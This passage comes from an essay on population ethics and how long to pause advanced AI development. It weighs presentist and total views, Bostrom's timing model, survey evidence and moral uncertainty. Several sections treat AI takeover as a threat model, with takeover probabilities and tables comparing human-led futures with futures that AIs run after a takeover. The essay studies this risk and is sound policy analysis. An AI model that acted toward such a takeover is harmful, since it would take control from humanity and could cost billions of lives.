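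*Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for humans without claiming that only biological humans have value. It likens this preference to the way people favor their own relatives over strangers with similar traits. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, gives a reason that doesn't depend on biology, which is that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Someone who loves music, friendship and jokes has a reason to want a future with beings who will carry them on. AIs who did so might be better heirs than distant human descendants who no longer cared about any of them.

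To show that few people care much about the species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers through two hellish years and dies painfully, and then different humans take over. He expects most people to choose the first.

They probably would, but the first future is also far better for everyone alive. In a fairer test, they would get the same hundred good years in both futures, and then either humans or equally happy aliens would replace them. Many people would still choose humans, which isn't irrational.

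Still, Barnett is right that this preference is not part of the total view. It can give people a reason to pause, but they can't make that reason astronomically strong by multiplying it by the number of possible happy lives, since on the total view the aliens' lives count as much as human lives. People who hold the preference have to say how many years of life the man with heart failure could fairly be asked to give up for human continuity.

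### AI minds are merely possible people too

A pause changes which AI minds exist, just as it changes which children are born. If development stopped for ten years, different companies would build the AIs of 2040, using different data and methods.

Whether they would also be different individuals depends on what determines an AI's identity. *Is it wrong to create an AI agent* describes a programmer who can give a new AI a happy or a sad disposition. If the setting determines which individual comes into existence, the sad AI can't complain that it could have been happy, and the non-identity problem arises again. If the same AI would exist either way, a programmer who makes it sad harms it, just as a pregnant woman would harm her child by refusing a painless treatment that would double the length of the child's life. Even if changing one setting wouldn't produce a different individual, ten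 years of different research very probably would.

If AIs can be people in the morally relevant sense, most future ones are merely possible people. The next table compares a human-led future with one that AIs run after a takeover. It assumes that people in the human-led future would have a welfare level of 50, that any AI minds would be as numerous as those people, and that the narrow and wide views accept the procreation asymmetry. It leaves out the eight billion deaths, which count against the takeover on all these views.

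| Who exists after the takeover | Narrow view favours | Wide view favours | Total view favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or machines that feel nothing | Neither future | Neither future | The human future |
| AI minds at level 80 | Neither future | The AI future | The AI future |
| AI minds at level 20 | Neither future | The human future | The human future |
| AI minds at level −50 | The human future | The human future | The human future |

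On a narrow view, Barnett's argument makes no difference unless the AIs would be miserable, because happy AI successors give us no more reason to act than happy human descendants do. On a wide view, the argument matters a great deal, because with AI successors we would be choosing between two populations rather than between some people and none. Mediocre AI lives would then count against a risky launch more than an empty world would, just as mediocre human lives do.

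Concern for AI systems themselves could also be a reason to delay. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. To make sure she is safe, her developers deceive her about where she is, erase her memories, punish unwanted thoughts with fear, and delete many copies of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways developers might wrong such a being, and conclude that developers should delay creating AI systems that merit moral consideration until these problems are resolved.

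The developers might answer that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would otherwise never have existed. Bradley and Saad reply that companies are unlikely to pay for enough pleasure to make up for the harm, just as most farms don't give their animals good lives. Even if they did, the benefit wouldn't cancel the wrong. Helping a colleague get a raise, for example, doesn't make it permissible to punch her. And pleasure for a later version of Emma doesn't benefit the copies the company has already deleted.

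This argument doesn't require anyone to think that happy AIs ought to exist, so it can appeal to people with person-affecting views. But it supports a temporary pause only if developers learn to make AI safe without mistreating it. Otherwise, it is a reason never to create such minds.

Copying makes it even harder to say who is merely possible. An AI system could be a single model, a character the model plays, or one of millions of separate conversations. The 2026 paper *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* holds that two systems could share the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Suppose a company stores a conscious AI in 2027 and runs a million copies of it in 2040. The company might be running one existing person a million times, or it might be creating a million new people.

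On the total view, it hardly matters whether the copies are new people, since a million happy copies add the same amount of happiness either way. On a person-affecting view, it matters a great deal, as in Thornley's case of the divided brain. If the copies are new people, their happiness gives us no reason to run them.

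## Do the wishes of people alive today already cover future generations?

A presentist gives no weight to the grandchildren the man with heart failure might have. But he is alive now, and he may badly want humanity to outlast him. If that wish counts, and billions of people share it, extinction would be worse than the loss of eight billion lives alone, even if possible people have no claims on anyone.

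Whether his wishes count in this way depends partly on what makes a life go well. On one theory, only experiences matter, so his worry about the future counts, as would his grief if he watched the last children grow up. But a launch that killed everyone within a minute would leave him no time to feel either. On another theory, a life goes better when the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. On that theory, a fatal launch would deprive him of both his remaining years and the future he hoped for.

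The second theory needs limits. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping the stranger recovers, and then forgetting the encounter. If the stranger recovers years later, Parfit's wish comes true, but it is hard to believe that this makes his own life better. A vague hope that people will still exist in the year 5000 may be like that. A biologist who has spent thirty years preparing vaccines for future epidemics has more at stake, because extinction would defeat her life's work.

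A legislature could also respect people's wishes without deciding whether fulfilling those wishes contributes to anyone's welfare. Citizens who want to save a cathedral they will never visit have some claim on public money simply because the country is theirs too.

People's wishes for humanity to survive add a limited amount to the loss from extinction. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone valued humanity's survival as much as ten more years of their own life, each would lose the equivalent of 50 years from extinction instead of 40. On the total view, if a population of eight billion would otherwise have continued for another billion years, the added loss would be about a hundred million times larger than those ten years per person. If people expect a successful launch to give them 1,400 years, a wish worth ten years hardly affects their choice. It matters only if they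 value posterity as much as a substantial share of whatever life they hope to have.

### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

In the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting only quality-adjusted years of life leaves out much of what ordinary people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thought the comparison with risky surgery made this omission harder to see, because a planner decides when to operate and the patient's preferences play no part.

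Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered. He sees it as one element of a more plausible view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories share the votes. He pointed out that the paper already covers concern for relatives, and he thinks this concern roughly cancels out between young and old. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off.

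That last answer is the weakest. The people who want the world not to end are existing people, and the paper's subtitle says it covers considerations for existing people. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that they may have preferences about possible future generations, but he treats this as one reason their stated wishes may differ from their interests. This is reasonable if welfare consists only of experiences, but if welfare includes getting what one wants, the model should include their wish that the world not end.

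Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected more strongly. He compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. This is unfair to presentists, who count every living person equally and can condemn murder. His better argument was that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very slim chances of immortality.

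Bostrom's basic figures support this. Suppose a generation with 40 years left could take a gamble with a 1% chance of living for 1,400 years, some chance of immediate extinction, and otherwise no change. The gamble raises their life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 34%. If our ancestors had taken a few gambles like that, we would probably not be here. A presentist can reply that most people dislike such gambles even for their own sakes, but few of us would want our existence to have depended on our ancestors' dislike of them.

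The two men also disagreed about what governments value. Bostrom said that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived, and not much to living people in other countries. Habryka pointed out that governments plan decades ahead on climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. He thought that they concentrate on the short term because the future is hard to predict, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on climate or nuclear waste, and that public debt may leave future generations worse off overall.

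Habryka conceded that nobody weighs future people equally, but insisted that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and evidence from budgets can't refute him. But his own examples are weaker than they look. Storing nuclear waste safely protects whoever is alive in 300 years, but it doesn't show that a government wants anyone to be alive then.

Matthew Barnett sided with Bostrom, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and that their behaviour shows it. Birth rates are falling across the world, emissions keep rising despite decades of climate debate, and people save little for distant descendants. If parents valued humanity far more than themselves, Barnett has argued, they would pass on most of their income instead of spending it.

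This evidence is poor. A couple who stop at one child aren't choosing extinction, since humanity's survival doesn't depend on their having a second. People also don't expect their savings to affect whether humanity survives. One of Barnett's critics noted that if our ancestors had saved a large part of their income for us, it would have barely changed humanity's chances of survival. A vote on AI, however, might change those chances.

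Barnett's better argument is that people's concern for humanity's future would have to be very strong to outweigh their wish to avoid Alzheimer's disease or keep their parents alive. He grants that most people have some such concern, and Habryka thinks it is that strong. Neither can settle the question with birth rates or waste policy, because people who have children or bury waste aren't choosing between a parent's life and the future of humanity.

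### Would our own lives lose their point?

Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to think the living have a large stake in posterity. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks each of us to imagine living to a normal old age, but with the Earth destroyed thirty days after our death. He also imagines that everyone has become infertile, so humanity would die out without anyone dying early. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after us.

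Scheffler thinks that in either case many of our activities would seem pointless. This is clearest for work that takes generations, such as the search for a cure for cancer, but he suspects that art, scholarship and even some everyday pleasures would seem less worthwhile too. Knowing that we ourselves will die doesn't stop us from finding things worth doing, so if he is right, the survival of strangers we will never meet matters more to us, in some respects, than our own.

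So far, this shows that we need future people, much as a teacher needs pupils. It gives a presentist a reason to dread extinction without giving future people any claim to exist. But Scheffler doesn't think our concern is selfish. Someone who despairs at the end of humanity must already care about something other than themselves. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that we love humanity. He offers this love, together with our wish for what we value to last, as an alternative to the idea that we have a duty to maximize happiness.

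Scheffler's argument therefore supports more than self-interest but less than the total view. A person can want humanity to continue for its own sake and still deny that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them. Ten million people who kept science, music and friendship going would give his cancer researcher most of what she needs, but on the total view ten billion equally happy people would be a thousand times better. It also matters how far away humanity's end is, since most of us know that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable and still go to work.

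The argument also applies awkwardly to AI. People lose heart only if they know that the end is coming, and a superintelligence might kill everyone without warning. If a launch succeeded, people who expected to live for 1,400 years might need successors less than we do, since a researcher could hope to finish her project herself. The man who dies during a pause may take comfort in knowing that others will carry on after him, as Scheffler describes, but he still loses the years he could have lived.

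### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people how bad extinction would be, adapting Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

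The researchers describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Different groups read different versions. The table gives the share who chose the second difference among 1,251 British and 855 American participants, excluding those who ranked the outcomes in another order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
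| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants live in a long-lasting utopia | 77% | 67% |

The infertility result is uncertain, because the American figure was not significantly higher than the basic version's. Among Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% in the basic version to 77% in the utopian one. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% gave that answer even in the basic version, although only 28 of them answered that question.

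Barnett cites the basic result as evidence that people aren't longtermists. It does show that most of them don't spontaneously reason like Parfit, but they could still care a lot about posterity. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of all later generations. Someone who valued those generations as highly as four billion living people would still say that the first difference was greater.

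Schubert and colleagues also warn against treating the basic answers as people's considered views. They think participants focused on the victims and forgot about the long term, since a short reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

We can't tell from the utopian version why people changed their minds. It described a future without war, crime or sadness, but it also described extinction as the destruction of all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have cared about the happy people, and others about preserving knowledge and culture.

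In the more recent *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. In each of three samples, 66% to 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and 6% to 10% said it would be good. Anyone who counts people's wishes has to count those of the second group too. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for why extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to uphold a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

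The duty to future generations is ambiguous. A respondent might mean that we should make sure there are future generations, which would be direct concern for possible people, or only that we shouldn't harm the ones who will come.

How much priority people gave to preventing extinction depended heavily on how they were asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about it alone, 63% of Americans agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions also varied more about extinction than about any other issue on the list.

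This wasn't because people thought extinction very unlikely, either. The median American in the first survey put the chance this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before prevention became the top priority. In one experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But neither this question nor training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences changed how participants divided resources between extinction and other problems.

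These results fit Barnett's view that the concern is real but limited better than Habryka's view that it is very strong, though they don't settle the matter. People can rank healthcare first among public priorities without accepting a higher risk of extinction to get cures sooner, and the researchers say they didn't closely examine how much people favour those already alive.

### Do people think it is good to add happy people?

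Nine experiments by Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), reported in *Population ethical intuitions*, bear more directly on the philosophical question. The 5,776 participants judged imaginary populations that differed in size and in how well people lived. On average, they thought it good to add a happy person and bad to add an unhappy one, so they did not regard creating new people as neutral.

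If most people really believe this, they reject the idea behind person-affecting views, and those who want humanity to continue may want it partly for the sake of the people who would live. But a reader commenting on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online summary of the research, objected that it is very hard to get people to consider only the new person. Someone who says that another happy child would be good may be thinking of her parents, or of the taxes she will pay. The researchers conceded that participants may misread such questions.

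In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical intuitions*, evaluator Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in the finding because he expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. His doubt is reasonable, since the cases that trouble philosophers usually involve three options rather than two.

The earlier study's result is also less clear. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), the average answer was 4.45, barely above the midpoint. Those who said yes were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22), so people's feelings about extinction must come mostly from other sources.

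The participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments also cared about average welfare. Some even preferred adding suffering people to a world whose inhabitants were even worse off, because this raised the average. Few philosophers would defend that judgment. A legislature can learn from such surveys what its citizens believe, which matters if their wishes count, but not whether they are right.

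### What support for slowing AI leaves open

Polls about AI policy reveal even less about people's concern for possible people. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites polls as signs that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. But a person might want AI to slow down because she fears for her job, her own life, her daughter's life or the survival of humanity. The first three reasons concern existing people, so a strict presentist could give the pollster the same answer.

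A more useful poll would keep the effects on living people fixed. Pollsters could ask whether respondents would accept a year's delay in new cures to prevent a disaster that would hurt nobody now alive but would leave no later generations, and then whether they would accept the same delay to prevent an equal loss to the living. Without questions like these, neither supporters of a pause nor supporters of acceleration can claim to know whether the public shares the pause supporters' concern for the people of 2060.

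### Who has to agree to the gamble?

Häggström, a mathematician, thinks people's wishes should govern the decision, not merely enter the calculation. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies, Häggström complains, haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

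Häggström asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because although informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse, no large project could ever go ahead if everyone on Earth had a veto. In his response to Bostrom's paper, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist.

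The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance that AI development ends in extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 of them, so agreeing to one release does not imply agreeing to the whole series.

One objection is that the man with heart failure never agreed to wait. If a legislature imposes a ten-year pause and he dies in the fourth year, it has made a decision about his life without his consent, just as a company would have by launching. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default. If 55% of the world wanted to launch, that might not count as a solid majority, in which case the other 45% would get their way.

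A patient may accept a dangerous operation for himself, but if it might also kill everyone else in the hospital, they should have a say. Launching advanced AI exposes people to a new danger, whereas waiting leaves sick people with the diseases they already have. Extinction is also permanent, while voters can end a pause a year later. These are good reasons to ask for a stronger justification from those who want to launch, especially if the risk is high. They are weaker if the risk is low, because the state would be using force to stop people from building something that might save the sick, and for those who die waiting, the delay is as final as a failed launch.

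Possible people can't consent to any policy. The girl who might be born in 2040 can't agree to a launch that could prevent her birth, but she can't agree to a pause either, and neither can the different children who would be born without one. A rule that required their consent would forbid every policy that affects who is born. Even among the living, about two billion children are too young to give informed consent, so adults would have to decide for them.

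Votes therefore protect future generations only as far as voters want to protect them, and those wishes can change. Everyone alive might one day agree to Parfit's bargain, in which they live for a thousand years and have no children. Nobody would die early, and everyone would have consented and got what they wanted. Anyone who still thinks this would be a terrible way for human history to end needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the living want.

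## How does the best length of a pause change with the weight given to possible people?

About 62 million people die each year, a little under 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose an early launch would have saved all of them, and only existing people count. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 0.8 percentage points, so a reduction of one percentage point justifies a delay of about 1.3 years. On the total view, if humanity would otherwise last a billion years, the same reduction justifies a delay of 10 million years.

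Matthew Barnett would accept a one-year pause that cut risk by ten percentage points, which is about 13 times the minimum reduction needed to justify a pause of that length by head count. He would reject a ten-year pause that cut risk by one point, which is about an eighth of the minimum for that length. On the total view, both pauses would be well worth the delay.

Counting deaths is a crude test because it ignores how many years of life each person loses. If superintelligence cured diseases but didn't stop ageing, most of the people who died during a delay would have gained perhaps ten years each, while a failed launch would take 40 years from the average person. The minimum yearly reduction in risk needed to justify a delay would then fall to about 0.2 percentage points. A parent who thought only of a young child, whose yearly risk of death may be 0.02%, would accept an even smaller reduction.

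People who agree on the exchange rate can still disagree about a pause. In one online exchange, a supporter of acceleration and a critic gave similar chances that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years, about 4% and 6% respectively. At 4%, a one-year pause would have to remove a fifth of the risk to pass the head-count test, and a pause much longer than five years would fail even if it removed all of the risk. The supporter doubted that a one-year pause would achieve much. The critic put the chance of an AI takeover at 30%, guessed that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, and thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the chance of a takeover by a third or a half. On those figures, the pause would save 5% to 7.5% of living people in expectation, while about 1.6% would die during it, so the critic's case didn't depend on counting future generations.

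A launch is a single gamble, and if it succeeds, nobody has to take the same risk again the next year. Some people object that a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year for the sake of speed would probably be gone within a century. That is true (the chance is about 63%), but only because such a society repeats the risk every year.

### Waiting is risky for humanity too

Humanity couldn't wait 10 million years for a safer launch, because something else would probably kill everyone first. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a minimalist model, published by Binder in 2021, that weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching. The model leaves out the people who die of old age before the launch. In it, the best launch date is the one that gives humanity the best chance of a long future, so the model suits someone who thinks possible people outweigh everyone else.

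Let μ be the yearly background risk of extinction, and P the launch risk after t years of waiting. The chance that humanity survives the wait and then launches successfully is

e^(−μt) × (1 − P).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first part by a fraction μ, but it also makes the launch safer, which increases the second part. Humanity should wait as long as the second part is growing faster, in proportion, than the first is shrinking. If the launch risk falls at a continuous rate r, the two are equal when

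P = μ/(μ + r).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches about 0.9%.

If we replace μ with an individual's yearly risk of death, the same formula gives almost exactly the presentist answer. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the accepted launch risk is 19.2%, the same as in his model when a successful launch makes people immortal. Presentists accept much more launch risk because, on these figures, a living person is 25 times as likely to die in a given year as humanity is to go extinct.

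In the model, a constant background risk will eventually end humanity, so it is always right to launch at some point, however dangerous the launch is. This assumes that the background risk never fades by itself and that a successful launch removes it. Someone who expects governments to get better at preventing pandemics and nuclear war has less reason to hurry. Bostrom also cites a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner that favours speed. In that model, people can already build technology that could destroy humanity but can't yet afford much protection, and faster growth can shorten this dangerous period.

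### From no weight to overwhelming weight

Bostrom's formula covers people alive today, and Binder's covers humanity's long future. The following illustration comes from neither author. It adds the two together, with an adjustable weight on possible people:

value of launching at t = E(t) + wF × e^(−μt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

In Bostrom's basic model, E(t) is the expected remaining life of the average living person. F is the total number of years that possible people would live after a successful launch, divided by the number of people alive today. If the population stayed at its present size for a million years, F would be about a million. The weight w runs from 0, for a presentist, to 1, for someone who values a year of a possible person's life as much as a year of a living person's.

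In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives each living person about 1,400 years of life. So when wF, the weight given to possible people, is 1,400, all possible people together have as much at stake as everyone alive. The table assumes a launch risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Stake of possible people compared with that of the living | wF | Best wait | Launch risk accepted |
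|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| A tenth | 140 | 10.3 years | 17.0% |
| Equal | 1,400 | 16.3 years | 9.0% |
| Ten times | 14,000 | 31.0 years | 1.9% |
| A hundred times | 140,000 | 36.9 years | 1.0% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 37.7 years | 0.9% |

The best pause is always far shorter than 10 million years. That is the longest delay that one percentage point of safety could justify, and humanity shouldn't wait that long if a much shorter pause would provide the same safety. After 38 years, the launch risk is so low that another year of waiting would add more background risk than the launch risk it removed. Even with no background risk, someone who expected a billion-year future would launch after about 169 years, when the launch risk had fallen to about one in 100 million.

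Even a very small weight on possible people is enough to change the best length of a pause. With a million-year future, possible people have as much at stake as the living when each year of their lives counts for about 1/700 as much as a year of ours. With a billion-year future, the fraction is about 1/700,000. Someone who says that future generations matter "a little" may therefore be committed to nearly the same pause as someone who holds the total view, depending on how little they mean.

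The difference between the views is also smaller than it looks in the table, because at the actual death rate the presentist's best wait is already about 20 years. The choice is then between 20 years and 38, and an equal stake gives a best wait of about 25 years.

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom should take responsibility for studying the presentist side first and postponing the other. The complaint has some merit, because a policymaker who read only Bostrom's basic result would see the shortest wait in the table, and modest concern for future generations would add years to that wait.

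### When even the total view says launch

The speed of safety research can matter more than the weight on possible people. The next table keeps the initial risk at 50% and the background risk at 0.1% a year, and compares the two extremes.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait if only existing people count | Best wait if possible people outweigh everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | None |
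| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 21 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

In the first row, even someone who cares almost entirely about the far future should launch immediately, despite a 50% risk of extinction. Waiting a year would lower the launch risk by only 0.025 percentage points, while the background risk would lower the chance of success by 0.05 points. With an initial risk of 50%, the total view favours waiting only if the launch risk falls by more than about 0.1% of its current level each year.

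When a launch is already fairly safe, researchers must reduce the remaining risk at a faster rate to justify waiting. If the initial risk is 1%, waiting helps only if they can reduce it by nearly 10% a year. Someone who holds the total view and thinks superintelligence is unlikely to kill anyone may therefore want to launch as soon as possible, to protect humanity from other dangers.

The views are furthest apart when safety research is slow but not useless. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the average living person does best if AI is launched immediately, while humanity's long-term prospects are best if the launch waits 170 years, too late for anyone now alive to benefit. A compromise of a few years would not come close to satisfying both sides. Discounting the future narrows the gap somewhat. According to Bostrom's tables, people who count only the living but discount the future by 3% a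 year would wait 29 years in this case.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

A legislator may find each of these views partly convincing. Greaves and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that any honest inquirer should be uncertain about population ethics, since the impossibility theorems show that every theory of it has unwelcome implications.

The simplest policy is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give an example of how this goes wrong. Someone is 10% confident in egoism and 90% confident in utilitarianism, with the 90% divided equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version gets only 9%, so the policy would require this person to act as an egoist. The policy also ignores how much is at stake according to the other theories.

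Greaves and Ord examine a method they call maximizing expected moral value, which takes account of the stakes. We multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by our confidence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. We often deal with uncertainty about facts in the same way. The chance that an unlocked bicycle will be stolen on a given day may be less than 5%, but people lock their bicycles because turning a key takes so little effort.

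In Greaves and Ord's example, people alive today can give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. That makes 10,000 future generations, so the sacrifice saves a tenth of a generation in expectation and gives up the equivalent of a thousandth of one. The net benefit on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss on a person-affecting view. Someone who thinks the total view is only about one-hundredth as likely to be true as the person-affecting view should therefore make the sacrifice. Greaves and Ord say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals in such cases.

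Confidence in the total view also affects the best length of a pause. In the timing illustration, it works exactly like the weight w, provided both views place the same value on a year of a living person's life. With a million-year future, a legislator who is 98.6% sure of presentism and gives the total view the remaining 1.4% should wait 31 years instead of 9.4.

### How far should the total view prevail?

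This result depends on comparing the two theories on a single scale. It seems natural to assume that both give a year of your life the same value and differ only on whether possible people count as well. But some philosophers think we should adjust the scales to give each theory equal influence, for example by treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally important on both. Greaves and Ord find that the total view then dominates other theories much less easily, and that the outcome depends on technical details. Other philosophers deny that we can compare the theories at all.

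Greaves and Ord also leave out theories that don't rank every pair of outcomes or whose rankings are circular, which excludes the kind of neutrality Broome called greedy. They don't cover views that are only about what we must and may do, which is how Thornley defines person-affecting views. A legislator who is drawn to one of these views can't use it directly in the calculation.

Theories with a single neutral level, like Broome's, add another complication. Greaves and Ord call these critical-level theories. If someone is equally confident in the total view and in a theory with a critical level of 60, the two together behave like one theory with a critical level of 30. Future lives at level 50 would then still count in favour of survival, but lives at level 20 would count against it, and enough of them could outweigh everything else.

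Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views, like the total view, have stakes that grow without limit as the population grows. In the earlier example of a trillion future people, of whom 1% are miserable, the total view values their lives at 49,000 (in billions of units of welfare) and a strict asymmetric view values them at −500. The asymmetric view outweighs the total view only if we think it is at least 98 times as likely to be true. If 20% of the lives were miserable, the values would be 30,000 and −10,000, and the asymmetric view would need to be only three times as likely. Reasoning by expected moral value can therefore lead to extreme caution about creating a large future as well as to extreme efforts to secure one.

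The main objection to the method is fanaticism. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the method inherits this problem from the theory that we should always maximize expected value. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Under the method, someone who considered this theory almost certainly false might still have to organise their whole life around it. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with the view that their own result is a reason to reject the method.

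The objection is strongest against theories that hardly anyone believes, and the total view isn't one of them. A legislator who thinks the total view has a 20% chance of being true would not be fanatical to let it influence the decision, but should hesitate to let it decide everything. It nearly does in the timing illustration with a million-year future, where 20% confidence leads to almost the same pause as complete certainty.

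### Letting the theories bargain

A moral parliament is designed to prevent a moral theory from dominating a decision just because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Bostrom (2009) suggested it as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord developed it into a method. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true, regardless of the stakes it implies. The delegates bargain and then vote.

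In the version Newberry and Ord favour, delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to make concessions, since otherwise the minority's favourite option might win. But the option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of choosing something that almost nobody supports. Delegates can be misled in this way only because they are imaginary and we can suppose that they never find out.

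Suppose 90 delegates are presentists who want a wait of 9.4 years, and 10 hold the total view and want 37.7. The next table uses the numbers from the timing illustration:

| Outcome | Expected life of the average living person | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4-year wait | 910 years | 81% |
| 37.7-year wait | 565 years | 95% |
| Lottery between the two, at 90 to 10 | 875 years | 82% |
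| 12-year wait | 901 years | 85% |

Both groups would do better with any wait from a little over 10 years to about 15 than with the lottery. With a 12-year wait, the presentists give up only 1% of what they could have had, because their best date is not much better than the dates just after it. Someone who maximized expected moral value with 10% confidence in the total view and a million-year future would wait about 36.5 years.

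A parliament can produce inconsistent decisions. If three theories have equal numbers of delegates, two-thirds might prefer option A to option B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Separate votes can also lead to a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. For example, delegates who hold the total view might give up votes on many smaller issues in return for a longer pause, but they can't make that trade if the parliament considers the pause separately. Putting every decision of a lifetime into one vote would solve the problem but would be far too complicated.

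Newberry and Ord also admit that their method doesn't settle its own rules, and that finding the right ones may be as hard as designing an ideal government. A legislator could get a different length of pause by changing the voting system. But every method that avoids fanaticism seems to have some drawback. They cite Nick Beckstead's proof that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent from one choice to the next.

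A parliament seems the better guide for deciding how long to wait, because the options form a scale and most people would accept something in between. Expected moral value better accounts for the fact that one side may have far more to lose, but anyone who uses it should state how much the answer depends on the assumed length of humanity's future.

### Measures that several views favour

Some policies don't require choosing between the views, such as doing more safety research without delaying development. Doubling the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 20% shortens the best wait by about two years for presentists and about 17 years for those who care mostly about the far future. Both groups get a safer launch, and the gap between their best waits halves.

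People who think technology becomes safe mainly through widespread use would still object, because they expect little from such research. Someone who accepts a strict procreation asymmetry may instead want researchers to concentrate on preventing futures full of suffering, because work that only makes survival more likely could lead to more people living miserable lives.

Publishing safety techniques could also backfire if some governments or companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government puts its risk from a nuclear attack at 1% a year. By Binder's formula, it would launch its AI once the launch risk fell to about 8.7%. If researchers published a technique that reduced that risk from 12% to 8%, the government would stop waiting and launch, at more than eight times the risk that is best for humanity's long-term survival. This is a reason to combine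 safety research with agreements about when to launch, rather than a reason not to do the research.

Research on ageing that doesn't depend on superintelligence would also bring the views' best pause lengths closer together, since fewer people would die during a pause. In the timing illustration, cutting the death rate by 90% would raise the presentist's best wait from 9.4 years to about 32, close to the 38 years that would be best for the far future.

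Supporters of acceleration doubt that longevity research can succeed quickly without advanced AI. One argued that more medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale liquid helium production. Some opponents of a rushed launch agree that money spent on AI would probably extend life sooner than the same money spent on biology. If they are right, longevity research is still worth funding, but a legislature shouldn't count on it to make a long pause harmless.

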